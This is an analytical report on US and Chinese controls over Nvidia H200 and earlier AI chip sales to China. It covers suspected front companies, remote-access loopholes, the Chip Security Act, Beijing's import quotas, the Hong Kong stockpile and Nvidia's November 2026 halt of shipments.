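Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 H200s under a licence and rents 1,000 of them to a software firm that the cloud company had named in advance as a remote user. The software firm then gives a password to a research institute on the Entity List.

Nvidia's confirmation that no barred party would get remote access and its verification that the cloud company and its customers would keep barred parties out have now both turned out to be wrong. If the software firm trains a model for the institute and gives it the weights, that also breaks the promise to keep barred parties out, because nobody disclosed the institute on the licence.

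The software firm may never have promised the US government anything. Nvidia made the statements to BIS, relying on the cloud company, which relied on its customer.

The software firm knows what it has done. The cloud company can see the account, the payments and the network addresses that connect to its servers, but if the institute connects through the software firm's network, its staff will look like the firm's employees. Nvidia would normally see none of this. BIS would probably have to learn about the arrangement from an informant, an intelligence agency or a journalist.

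Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At $27,000 a chip, the 10,000 H200s cost $270 million, so the civil penalty could in theory reach $540 million. BIS can also revoke licences and ban a company from receiving American exports.

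It's much less clear who would be penalised. BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving intent, but Nvidia would have a reasonable defence if it had passed on the buyer's assurances in good faith and had no reason to doubt them. Its position would be worse if BIS had made those assurances a condition of the licence, or if Nvidia had ignored warning signs.

The cloud company and the software firm are in China, where American authorities can't easily collect fines or make arrests. The realistic penalty for them is losing access to American technology. Alibaba or Tencent would take that threat seriously, but it would matter much less to a small software firm, whose owners could set up another company.

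An inspection wouldn't help much in this case, because inspectors would find all 10,000 chips where they should be. The table compares how well three kinds of check would work against different violations.

| Violation | Site inspection | Location signal from the chip | Cloud company's KYC checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer resells chips and they leave the site | Would probably reveal it | Would reveal it, if the signal still works | Would not reveal it |
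| A barred party uses the chips over a network | Would reveal it only with usage logs | Would not reveal it | Might reveal it |
| A customer gives model weights to a barred party | Would not reveal it | Would not reveal it | Would be unlikely to reveal it |

The January rule relies mainly on the last column, where the cloud company has to investigate its own paying customers.

### Maginfra and New Matrix

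Early in 2026 the Trump administration cleared New Matrix, one of the Chinese companies in Nvidia's applications, to build H200s into AI servers. A visit to the company's registered office would have raised questions. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of a New York Times investigation, describes the address as an empty grey shell in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory didn't list the company, which was 17 months old and had little online presence.

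The property managers told the reporters they had never seen New Matrix in their records (彭, 2026, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*). The newspaper had already reported on Maginfra, another approved company, in September. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper's reporters found empty offices at that company's address as well, and the receptionists at both buildings did not recognize the companies.

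Both companies also have links to businesses on the Entity List. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings:

- Li Bin, the founder of New Matrix, has ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm that Washington blacklisted in 2024, and to Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group with Chinese state backing.
- Maginfra shares patents and staff with Inspur, a large server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military.

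An empty office doesn't prove smuggling, because companies often register at one address and work at another, and a young company might not have moved in yet. Two analysts thought New Matrix could be a cover for businesses connected with Wise Road, but 彭 notes that this is their conjecture and that no government has confirmed it. The evidence about Maginfra seems stronger, because shared patents and staff connect it directly to a blacklisted company in the same business. Patents are public, so a reviewer could have found the connection before approving anything.

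Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called both companies suspected smuggling fronts. The committee criticized Nvidia, saying it had asked "to depend on possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales to Chinese companies. The committee's announcement doesn't identify any chip that either suspected front smuggled.

Nvidia replied that its shipments were legal, and BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Neither reply explains how New Matrix passed a national security review. It may have passed because the review was rushed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

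The January rule also had a gap that suited a company like New Matrix. BIS required descriptions of KYC procedures and physical security only from the ultimate consignee, the final recipient. An assembler that receives the chips first, builds them into servers and sends them on is a party to the transaction, so it can't be on the Entity List. But the rule didn't require Nvidia to describe the assembler's premises, so thousands of H200s could pass through them without BIS having a description, unless officials asked for one or covered the premises in the individual licence.

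Washington cleared both companies, so on paper at least some of the approved sales depended on them. The published accounts don't show whether any chips went through either one. The licensing records listed the approved chips as not yet shipped, and Nvidia later reported its sales as a single total.

### Routes through other countries

The Entity List covers only foreign parties, so blacklisting Inspur did not stop Nvidia from supplying Aivres, a California server company with ties to Inspur. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company, for use by a Shanghai AI developer. The developer would use the chips over the internet, so they didn't have to enter China and nobody needed a licence to send them there.

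A year later the Commerce Department acted against such arrangements. Its rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted parties from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

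The new rule seems inconsistent with the H200 policy. BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and allowed them to rent those chips to other Chinese companies, as long as they screened and disclosed the users. It then moved to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The two policies are consistent if Commerce wanted Chinese developers to use the older chips it had licensed rather than Blackwells in data centres abroad.

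A week later Commerce moved to add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, the best known of them, which is based in Singapore, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Commerce posted the decision hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he resigned.

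The listing also affects the H200 licences, because Megaspeed would now count as a barred party. A Chinese cloud company that let Megaspeed use licensed H200s would break the promise about remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch smuggling by checking where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

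The bill would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would not necessarily require a device inside the chip. The Commerce Department would choose which method to require. If it chose attestations, the result could be close to the January rule, with the buyer supplying another set of documents.

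One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server at a known place to send it a message and time the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within that thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can also cause a delay. The method also depends on the chip having a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. Otherwise, a smuggler could move the chip and leave another device behind to answer for it.

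In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this."

Foster has an interest in the bill and said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it, so the evidence is one lawmaker's account of private conversations. The account is still plausible, because Nvidia could be able to track its chips but not want a law requiring it to, particularly if foreign customers dislike buying hardware that reports its location.

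In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill as too weak. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the two main objections follow from the bill's wording. The bill describes inspections as "periodic", which doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The deadlines are also longer than in the 2025 version, although Commerce could act sooner.

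The first objection is particularly strong for China, where inspectors can't arrive unannounced. Location signals would be more useful there because they don't require a visit, though a buyer could still disconnect the chips from the network. Commerce would then have to treat a missing signal as a warning.

The bill would have done more to address the concerns about New Matrix and Maginfra than the problem of a cloud customer sharing a password. A signal could show that servers had left the approved site, but it would not reveal that a barred party was renting chips over the internet, because those chips would not move.

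In November senators were considering three chip security bills, including this one, for the annual defence authorisation act. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That probably improved the bill's chances, but Congress had not agreed on a final text. If the bill passes in its March form, the requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after Commerce puts it into effect. It would not cover H200s already in Chinese data centres unless their owners later exported or transferred them.

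## China's own conditions, the Hong Kong stockpile and the end of shipments

Chinese companies that met every American condition still needed Beijing's separate approval to bring their H200s into mainland China. Beijing let in almost none in the first half of 2026. In the summer it admitted batches of about 10,000 for a few large companies and steered them towards Hong Kong for the rest, but Hong Kong lacked the data centres and electricity to run that many.

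### How a company got Beijing's approval

Nvidia applied for the American licence, but the Chinese buyer needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which decided on each purchase separately. The buyer had to tell officials how many H200s it needed and why, according to The Straits Times. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) adds that it had to explain why it couldn't use a Chinese-made chip instead.

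The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that in mid-August the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told customers they could order H200 products again if the NDRC consented.

The two governments' approvals didn't come in a fixed order. Nvidia needed a purchase order before it could apply to Washington, so a buyer might sign one long before Beijing approved the purchase. About ten companies had American approval by May, two months before reports that Chinese officials were inviting requests.

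The question about Chinese alternatives probably mattered most. A company that wanted H200s to run a finished model would have had a weak case, because Huawei's Ascend 950DT came much closer to the H200 at running models than at training them. Officials could therefore steer the chips towards training by choosing which requests to grant.

Keeping the chips on training would be harder, because an owner can switch an H200 from training to answering queries at any time. None of the reports describes a Chinese check on how companies used the chips after delivery. Beijing may not have needed one, because a company with only 10,000 H200s and a model to train has good reason to use them for training.

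### From a block to a small opening

Feng reports that Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 early in 2026, just after Washington had agreed to allow its sale to China. According to The Straits Times, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in May that the H200 had not yet brought in any revenue from China and that the company didn't know whether Beijing would let any of the chips in.

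Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Years of American export controls had already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Tom's Hardware overstates Beijing's role when it blames the fall on this blockade.

The change came in July, when The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases. A day later, a source gave the South China Morning Post a similar account. Because the Post had its own source, the easing is better supported than the August deliveries were at first, when every account relied on the Financial Times.

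Officials were still working out the total, but the reported ceiling of 200,000 chips was about a third of the number Washington had approved for Nvidia by May. If ten companies shared those chips equally, each would get 20,000, so a first batch of 10,000 could be half of a company's allocation.

These are small numbers for a leading AI company. The Straits Times notes that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. If each has about 2.3 times the H200's computing power, a batch of 10,000 H200s would provide about 1 percent of such a site's computing power.

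### Beijing's reasons

The Chinese government said very little publicly about the H200 itself. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, said that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues. The statement criticised American policy but didn't explain why China was blocking a chip that America had agreed to sell.

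The Straits Times gives two reasons for the block:

- A flood of American processors would set back the government's long-held goal of building its own chip industry.
- American-made chips could pose a cybersecurity risk.

The first reason fits Beijing's behaviour much better. If officials seriously believed that the H200 could leak data or let an outsider interfere with it, they would hardly have let ByteDance and Tencent train their models on it. Moving the chips to Hong Kong wouldn't remove the risk, since they would still be handling the same companies' data. The security worry may have been sincere, since a small quota limits the damage a compromised chip could do. But that worry doesn't explain why applicants had to discuss Chinese alternatives.

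Most of the conditions are meant to protect Chinese chipmakers. Each company gets enough H200s for the work that Chinese chips do worst, and has to fill its mainland data centres mostly with Chinese processors. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July easing a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve a shortage of computing power for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap soon.

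Another set of orders complicates this explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with American export rules. At roughly $12,000 each, the cards had a combined sticker price of more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in its best quarter.

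If Beijing let in all of those cards, Chinese companies would depend on Nvidia far more than they would with a few hundred thousand H200s. But the companies had only ordered the cards, and the report doesn't establish whether Beijing had agreed to the imports. The companies may have hoped that officials would worry less about a weaker product.

### Did the chips reach the mainland?

Accounts of the August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent seem to differ on where the chips went. BGR reported in a September article that they stopped in Hong Kong, but according to other accounts they crossed into the mainland.

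| Account | What it reports about location | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, August | About 10,000 chips for each company entered the mainland; Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance kept outside | The Financial Times, citing two people |
| Hong Kong Economic Journal, August | Beijing approved a small number of imports; companies could also send chips to Hong Kong and use them there | The same Financial Times report |
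| AsiaOne, November | China let some chips in over recent months; large-volume imports still lacked approval | Reuters, citing three people |

According to the August accounts, Beijing let a first batch of chips into the mainland and offered Hong Kong as the destination for the rest of the chips Washington had approved, up to about 90,000 more for each company by the Financial Times's figures. Articles that mention only the Hong Kong chips give the impression that none reached the mainland.

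So the evidence suggests that the first batches ended up on the mainland. Reuters had more sources than the Financial Times and reported nearly three months later, when people in the trade had had time to learn where the chips went. But the two groups of sources may overlap, and none of the Chinese companies Reuters asked for comment responded.

Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, disclosed in mid-July that deliveries to the Chinese market had begun in very limited numbers. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that a senior American official told Congress that small numbers had gone to China and Hong Kong, without a figure for either.

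The Financial Times's sources expected more mainland firms to get approval soon for similar amounts. By early November, several other major Chinese internet companies, which Reuters didn't name, had each obtained about 10,000 chips, according to one of its sources. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, so some H200s on the mainland may have arrived without NDRC approval.

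### One city, two customs rules

Hong Kong is part of China, but its Basic Law makes it a separate customs territory with its own border controls. Goods that land there must clear mainland customs before they can enter the mainland. Beijing could therefore let a company take delivery of H200s in Hong Kong without admitting the chips to the mainland market, which it was trying to reserve for Chinese chipmakers.

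American export rules also treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China until December 2020, when BIS removed it as a separate destination after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since. An H200 sent there requires the same licence as one sent to Shanghai, counts towards the same export cap and is subject to the same ban on military users.

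A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore reached China in American law but not in Chinese customs law. Whether it can legally go on to the mainland under its American licence depends on what the licence covers:

- If the licence names a data centre on the mainland, Hong Kong is only a stop on the way, and the journey should need no further American permission.
- If the licence names a company's site in Hong Kong, the company might later want to move the chips to its own site in Guangdong. American rules control shipments between foreign countries and changes of user or use within one country, and this move is neither. But a licence covers only the transaction in the application, which included a description of security at the buyer's site, so a careful company would ask BIS first.
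- If the chips pass to a different company, even a sister company in the same group, the user has changed. The new user would need a separate licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse.

The last case could easily arise. A Chinese group may operate in Hong Kong through a subsidiary set up there, and that subsidiary may have taken delivery of the chips. If Beijing later opened the border to them, the American rules might prevent the group from handing them to its mainland business.

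BIS does not appear to have said publicly how it would treat chips that are shipped onward from Hong Kong. It had little reason to object in principle, because its January 2026 rule allowed sales to mainland buyers. American officials would care more about who ended up with the chips, and a long stay in a warehouse gives more people a chance to divert them.

### Too little room and power

Hong Kong has too few data centres to take large numbers of H200s, and there were worries about its power supply, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. These limits made it hard for companies to run their chips there as a compromise. People familiar with the matter hoped Beijing would gradually relax its restrictions, which suggests they didn't see Hong Kong as a long-term solution.

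Nvidia specifies a maximum power draw of 700 watts for the H200. If a company had permission to buy 100,000 and brought 10,000 into the mainland, the other 90,000 would need up to 63 megawatts in Hong Kong. Running 600,000 H200s would take up to 420 megawatts for the chips alone. The rest of each server, the network equipment and the cooling would add much more.

A company can also lose money by keeping the chips in storage, because AI hardware loses value as faster products arrive. A company that has paid for 10,000 H200s gets nothing from them until it finds somewhere to run them. Chinese regulators could therefore discourage purchases above the mainland quota without forbidding them, by permitting them in a place where few companies would want to buy.

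Officials may have overestimated how many H200s Hong Kong could hold. But the shortage of space also served Beijing's industrial aim, because it kept the number of H200s in use low while mainland data centres stayed open to Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

### How large was the stockpile?

Two figures for the unused chips appeared in the press, three months apart:

- In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. The accounts of its article don't place them in Hong Kong.
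- On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter gave that number.

The first number covers chips that Nvidia owned, wherever they were, and the second covers chips in one city, regardless of owner. The difference of 100,000 therefore doesn't show that a stockpile grew by that amount. The two numbers could largely cover the same chips.

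Nvidia's sales under the licences were also too small to account for the November figure of 600,000 chips. Those sales brought in less than $890 million in the quarter to 26 July and $2.4 billion in the next, or less than $3.3 billion in all. At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying early in the year, that would be at most about 122,000 H200s. If 600,000 were in Hong Kong, Nvidia or its partners must have sent most of them there before recording a sale.

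That would have been possible, but it raises three problems:

- A chip needs an export licence to go to Hong Kong even if nobody has bought it yet. BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips for China by 11 May, slightly fewer than the reported stockpile, so at least some of the chips would have needed later approvals.
- Kessler said in mid-July that very few chips had shipped. Nearly all of the stockpile would then have reached Hong Kong in less than four months.
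- The American tariff could have come to about $4 billion on 600,000 chips, at $6,750 each. This is more than Nvidia had earned from all its licensed sales to China, and the importer couldn't get it back if Beijing refused the chips.

Reuters's sources may still be right. Nvidia owed no tariff on chips that had entered the United States before 15 January, and BIS approved more sales after May. Nvidia could also afford to hold a large stock, since it reported total inventories of $31.6 billion at the end of July. But 600,000 is more plausible as the number of H200s set aside for China than as an exact count of chips in Hong Kong warehouses.

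By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reported, citing one person familiar with the matter. Scarcity was pushing up mainland prices while the same product apparently sat unused in Hong Kong, which created an incentive to move the chips across the border.

### What Nvidia sold

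Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of the trade's size than press reports, though they give revenue rather than the number of chips. The first H200s shipped to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July and brought in less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Data-centre revenue that quarter was $89 billion, so the Chinese sales were less than about $890 million.

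Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the period.

Converting the sales figure into a number of chips requires a price, and reported prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found a university purchase, dated 21 October, that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The table compares this with the price from early in the year and the October server quote. It assumes about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the currency conversions in Reuters's November reports.

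| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price to Chinese buyers, early 2026 | $27,000 | about 89,000 |
| University purchase, October 2026 | about $67,000 | about 36,000 |
| One eighth of the server quote, October 2026 | about $115,000 | about 21,000 |

The first row is probably closest to the truth. The other prices are what an end buyer would pay, including dealers' margins, and the server quote also covers memory, processors and the rest of the machine. Nvidia doesn't receive that extra money. Still, it could see how much mainland buyers were willing to pay, and it may have charged more in the autumn than in early spring. The number of chips was therefore probably somewhat below 89,000, but it's unlikely to have been as low as 36,000.

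The known deliveries are smaller than this. ByteDance and Tencent together had about 20,000 H200s by mid-August, and some of those may belong to the previous quarter's sales. If "several" internet companies means four or five, they had 40,000 to 50,000 by early November. At the $27,000 price, the press accounts would leave out about 40,000 more.

Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker or to a buyer in Hong Kong, even if they haven't cleared mainland customs. Some of the chips behind the $2.4 billion were probably in the Hong Kong stockpile when Reuters described it. Smaller buyers may have received others without reporters finding out.

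### The halt

On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors on Nvidia's quarterly call that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." She added that the company's forecast included no such sales and that it had no current plans for more shipments, Reuters reported.

The forecast alone would have been weak evidence of this. In August Nvidia had also told investors to assume no data-centre computing revenue from China, and it then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter that forecast covered. Leaving China out let Nvidia avoid promising revenue that depended on two governments. The statement that shipments had stopped was new, and it is stronger evidence that the trade had ended for the time being.

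Some coverage went further than Kress, who described something that had already happened. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia "will stop selling" the chips, which sounds like a permanent decision. The headline of Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, is closer to Kress's words and is right that the American approvals were still in place.

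Kress gave no reason, but there are several possible explanations.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely reason shipments ended. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had no reason to send more until the NDRC approved imports on a larger scale. Companies that had received their 10,000 chips might not have been allowed to take more. This explanation does not explain the timing well, because Beijing had been just as restrictive in August and September, when Nvidia was selling more than ever.

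Nvidia may also have become more cautious. On the day of the call it announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's newly appointed chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace." The company was under pressure in Washington over suspected smuggling, and halting the shipments would have eased that pressure at a cost of only 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. But Jones is not reported to have connected the committee with the halt.

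The American rule of 16 November is a weaker explanation for the end of shipments. It dealt with data centres in other countries, not with licensed sales to China, and it came out a day before Kress spoke. A company doesn't usually wind down deliveries in a day, though Nvidia could have known about the rule in advance.

The halt didn't necessarily stop H200s from reaching the mainland. A Chinese company that already owned chips in Hong Kong could still bring them across without Nvidia shipping anything, if its American licence allowed the move and the NDRC agreed. Nvidia would have to decide whether to release any chips it still owned there to buyers. Kress didn't address either group of chips.

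Huang returned as chief executive later in November. He had argued for years that Nvidia should be allowed to sell in China, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". His return makes shipments somewhat more likely to resume than it seemed on 17 November, but no new ones appear to have been announced by early December. He could not have solved the problem in Hong Kong without the NDRC.

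## How the terms differed from the restrictions of 2022 to 2025

From 2022 until early 2025, Nvidia could sell its weaker AI chips to Chinese companies without a licence, and it had almost no chance of getting a licence for its stronger ones. BIS published limits, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them, and BIS then changed the limits. This pattern ended in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to avoid needing one.

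### October 2022: the first limits

In August 2022 the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the A100, its main data-centre chip at the time, or the newer H100. Converge Digest reported that the requirement also covered any chip at or above thresholds roughly equal to the A100. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, put the sales at risk at up to $400 million. Nvidia said the loss would depend partly on whether customers wanted its alternative products.

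In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a general rule. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of these limits:

- A score of 4,800 for computing power, on a measure that works almost exactly like TPP.
- A rate of 600 GB/s for exchanging data with other chips, leaving aside its working memory.

The limit on the speed of links between chips mattered because companies train large models on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Nvidia's A100 has a processing performance score of 4,992 and links that run at 600 GB/s, so officials seem to have written both 2022 limits around it, as they did with AMD's MI325X in 2026.

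BIS reviewed most applications for chips above the limits under a presumption of denial. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. By early 2024 Nvidia had received no licences to ship the restricted products to China.

Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links between its chips without reducing their computing power. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 GB/s to 400, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed.

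The H200 that Washington licensed in 2026 had the same TPP as the H800, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence for part of 2023. Both chips use the H100's processor. The H200 was still better for AI because its links and memory were faster.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China grew after the 2022 rule. Nvidia's annual report, filed in early 2024, shows China's share of data-centre revenue falling from 19 percent in the year to January 2023 to 14 percent in the following year, but its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* shows total data-centre revenue rising from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion. China's share was therefore worth about $2.9 billion in the first year and $6.7 billion in the second, even though the October 2023 rule cut sales in the last few months of the second year.

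### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged that chips outside its limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed test and limited total processing performance (TPP) instead. Officials said the new limits would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

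BIS also worried that Chinese companies would buy large numbers of smaller chips and combine them to match a restricted chip. It therefore added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A small chip with a modest TPP can have a high performance density.

For data-centre chips, the rule created three groups:

| Treatment for sales to China | TPP and performance density |
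|---|---|
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 25 days' notice to BIS | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| No licence or notice under these limits | Anything lower |

A chip at the density limit of 5.92 would reach a TPP of 4,800 if it measured about 811 square millimetres, which is very close to the size of the H100's processor. The density limit therefore applies much the same standard to small chips as the TPP limit applies to big ones.

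The notice procedure gave BIS and other agencies 25 days to object. The exporter needed a written purchase order and could not sell to a military buyer. It did not have to give notice if the chips later changed hands inside China. BIS treated chips for gaming computers more leniently, exempting those with a TPP below 4,800 and allowing more powerful ones to use the notice procedure.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, fell just outside the notice group. Its TPP of 2,368 was below the 2,400 threshold. It has about as much silicon as an H100, which gives it a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would also have triggered notice. Nvidia had told investors that it was working on products that would need neither a licence nor advance notice for each shipment.

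BIS's 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, so it was much better at keeping out training chips than chips for running finished models. The H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100. BIS didn't add a memory limit to its review policy until January 2026.

Some officials wanted these sales to continue. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they kept back the best ones.

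The rule quickly reduced Nvidia's sales to China. On 23 October the government told the company that the requirement applied immediately to five products, including the A800 and H800, leaving Nvidia less time to ship them. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of data-centre revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the quarter to January 2024, from as much as one-quarter in earlier years. If the share was 5 percent, sales to China were about $0.9 billion that quarter, compared with an average of $1.9 billion in the previous three quarters.

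Sales recovered once the H20 was on the market. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025, and said it could have shipped another $2.5 billion if it had not had to stop partway through. With those chips included, the H20 alone would have made up about 17 percent of data-centre revenue, close to China's 19 percent share in the year to January 2023. Some Chinese companies may have been buying early because they expected a ban.

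### April 2025: a licence for the H20

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The H100 and H200 already had more than three times the TPP allowed by the 2023 limit, so the rule mattered more to other countries than to China, although Becher credits it with blocking sales of both chips to China. In May the Trump administration said it would no longer enforce the worldwide requirement, but according to Covington it kept enforcing the one for China.

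The next real change for China came on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The H20 hadn't changed and was still below the published limits, so Nvidia could no longer tell from the regulations alone whether it was free to sell a chip.

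One group alleged that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of a separate American control on supercomputers. BIS had introduced that control in 2022 to stop companies from using certain chips in very large computing systems in China. Under the old approach, nobody had to tell BIS in advance where an H20 was going, so outsiders had to work out afterwards whether a buyer had built something illegal.

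The licence requirement stopped a large trade in H20 chips almost immediately. Nvidia first estimated a loss of $5.5 billion on H20 stock and existing orders with suppliers, and later reported a charge of $4.5 billion. It had designed the H20 mainly for China and could not easily sell its stock elsewhere. It also expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter. Companies in China could still buy weaker chips that needed no licence.

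### Summer 2025: sales in return for 15 percent

In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales. Becher reports that this followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, and that AMD got similar clearance for its MI308. The sales still required licences. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), officials began reviewing applications in late July, and some Chinese customers received licences over the next few weeks.

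In August the government announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue. This was the first time under these restrictions that Nvidia faced the prospect of paying for permission to sell. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had not yet published a regulation codifying the requirement (Fortune, 2025). In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money. It warned investors that a request for payment could lead to litigation.

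Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, and 15 percent of that would have been $1.2 billion. The 25 percent tariff probably raised no more than half that amount from the H200 in its best quarter.

There was very little revenue to share, because by 27 August Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences, and it left them out of its forecast. Sales billed to customers in China fell to $2.8 billion that quarter from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). That figure is a poor measure of the AI chip trade, because it includes other products and customers may use the chips somewhere other than their billing address, but it shows that Nvidia still had substantial other business in China.

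The summer arrangement looks like an early version of the 2026 terms. The government chose individual buyers and expected a share of the money, but it had not yet published the conditions or made the payment a tariff.

### The terms side by side

The table compares what each set of terms meant for Nvidia's sales to companies in China.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | 2026 |
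|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest Nvidia data-centre chip allowed | H800 | H20 | Chips weaker than the H20 | H20 | H200 |
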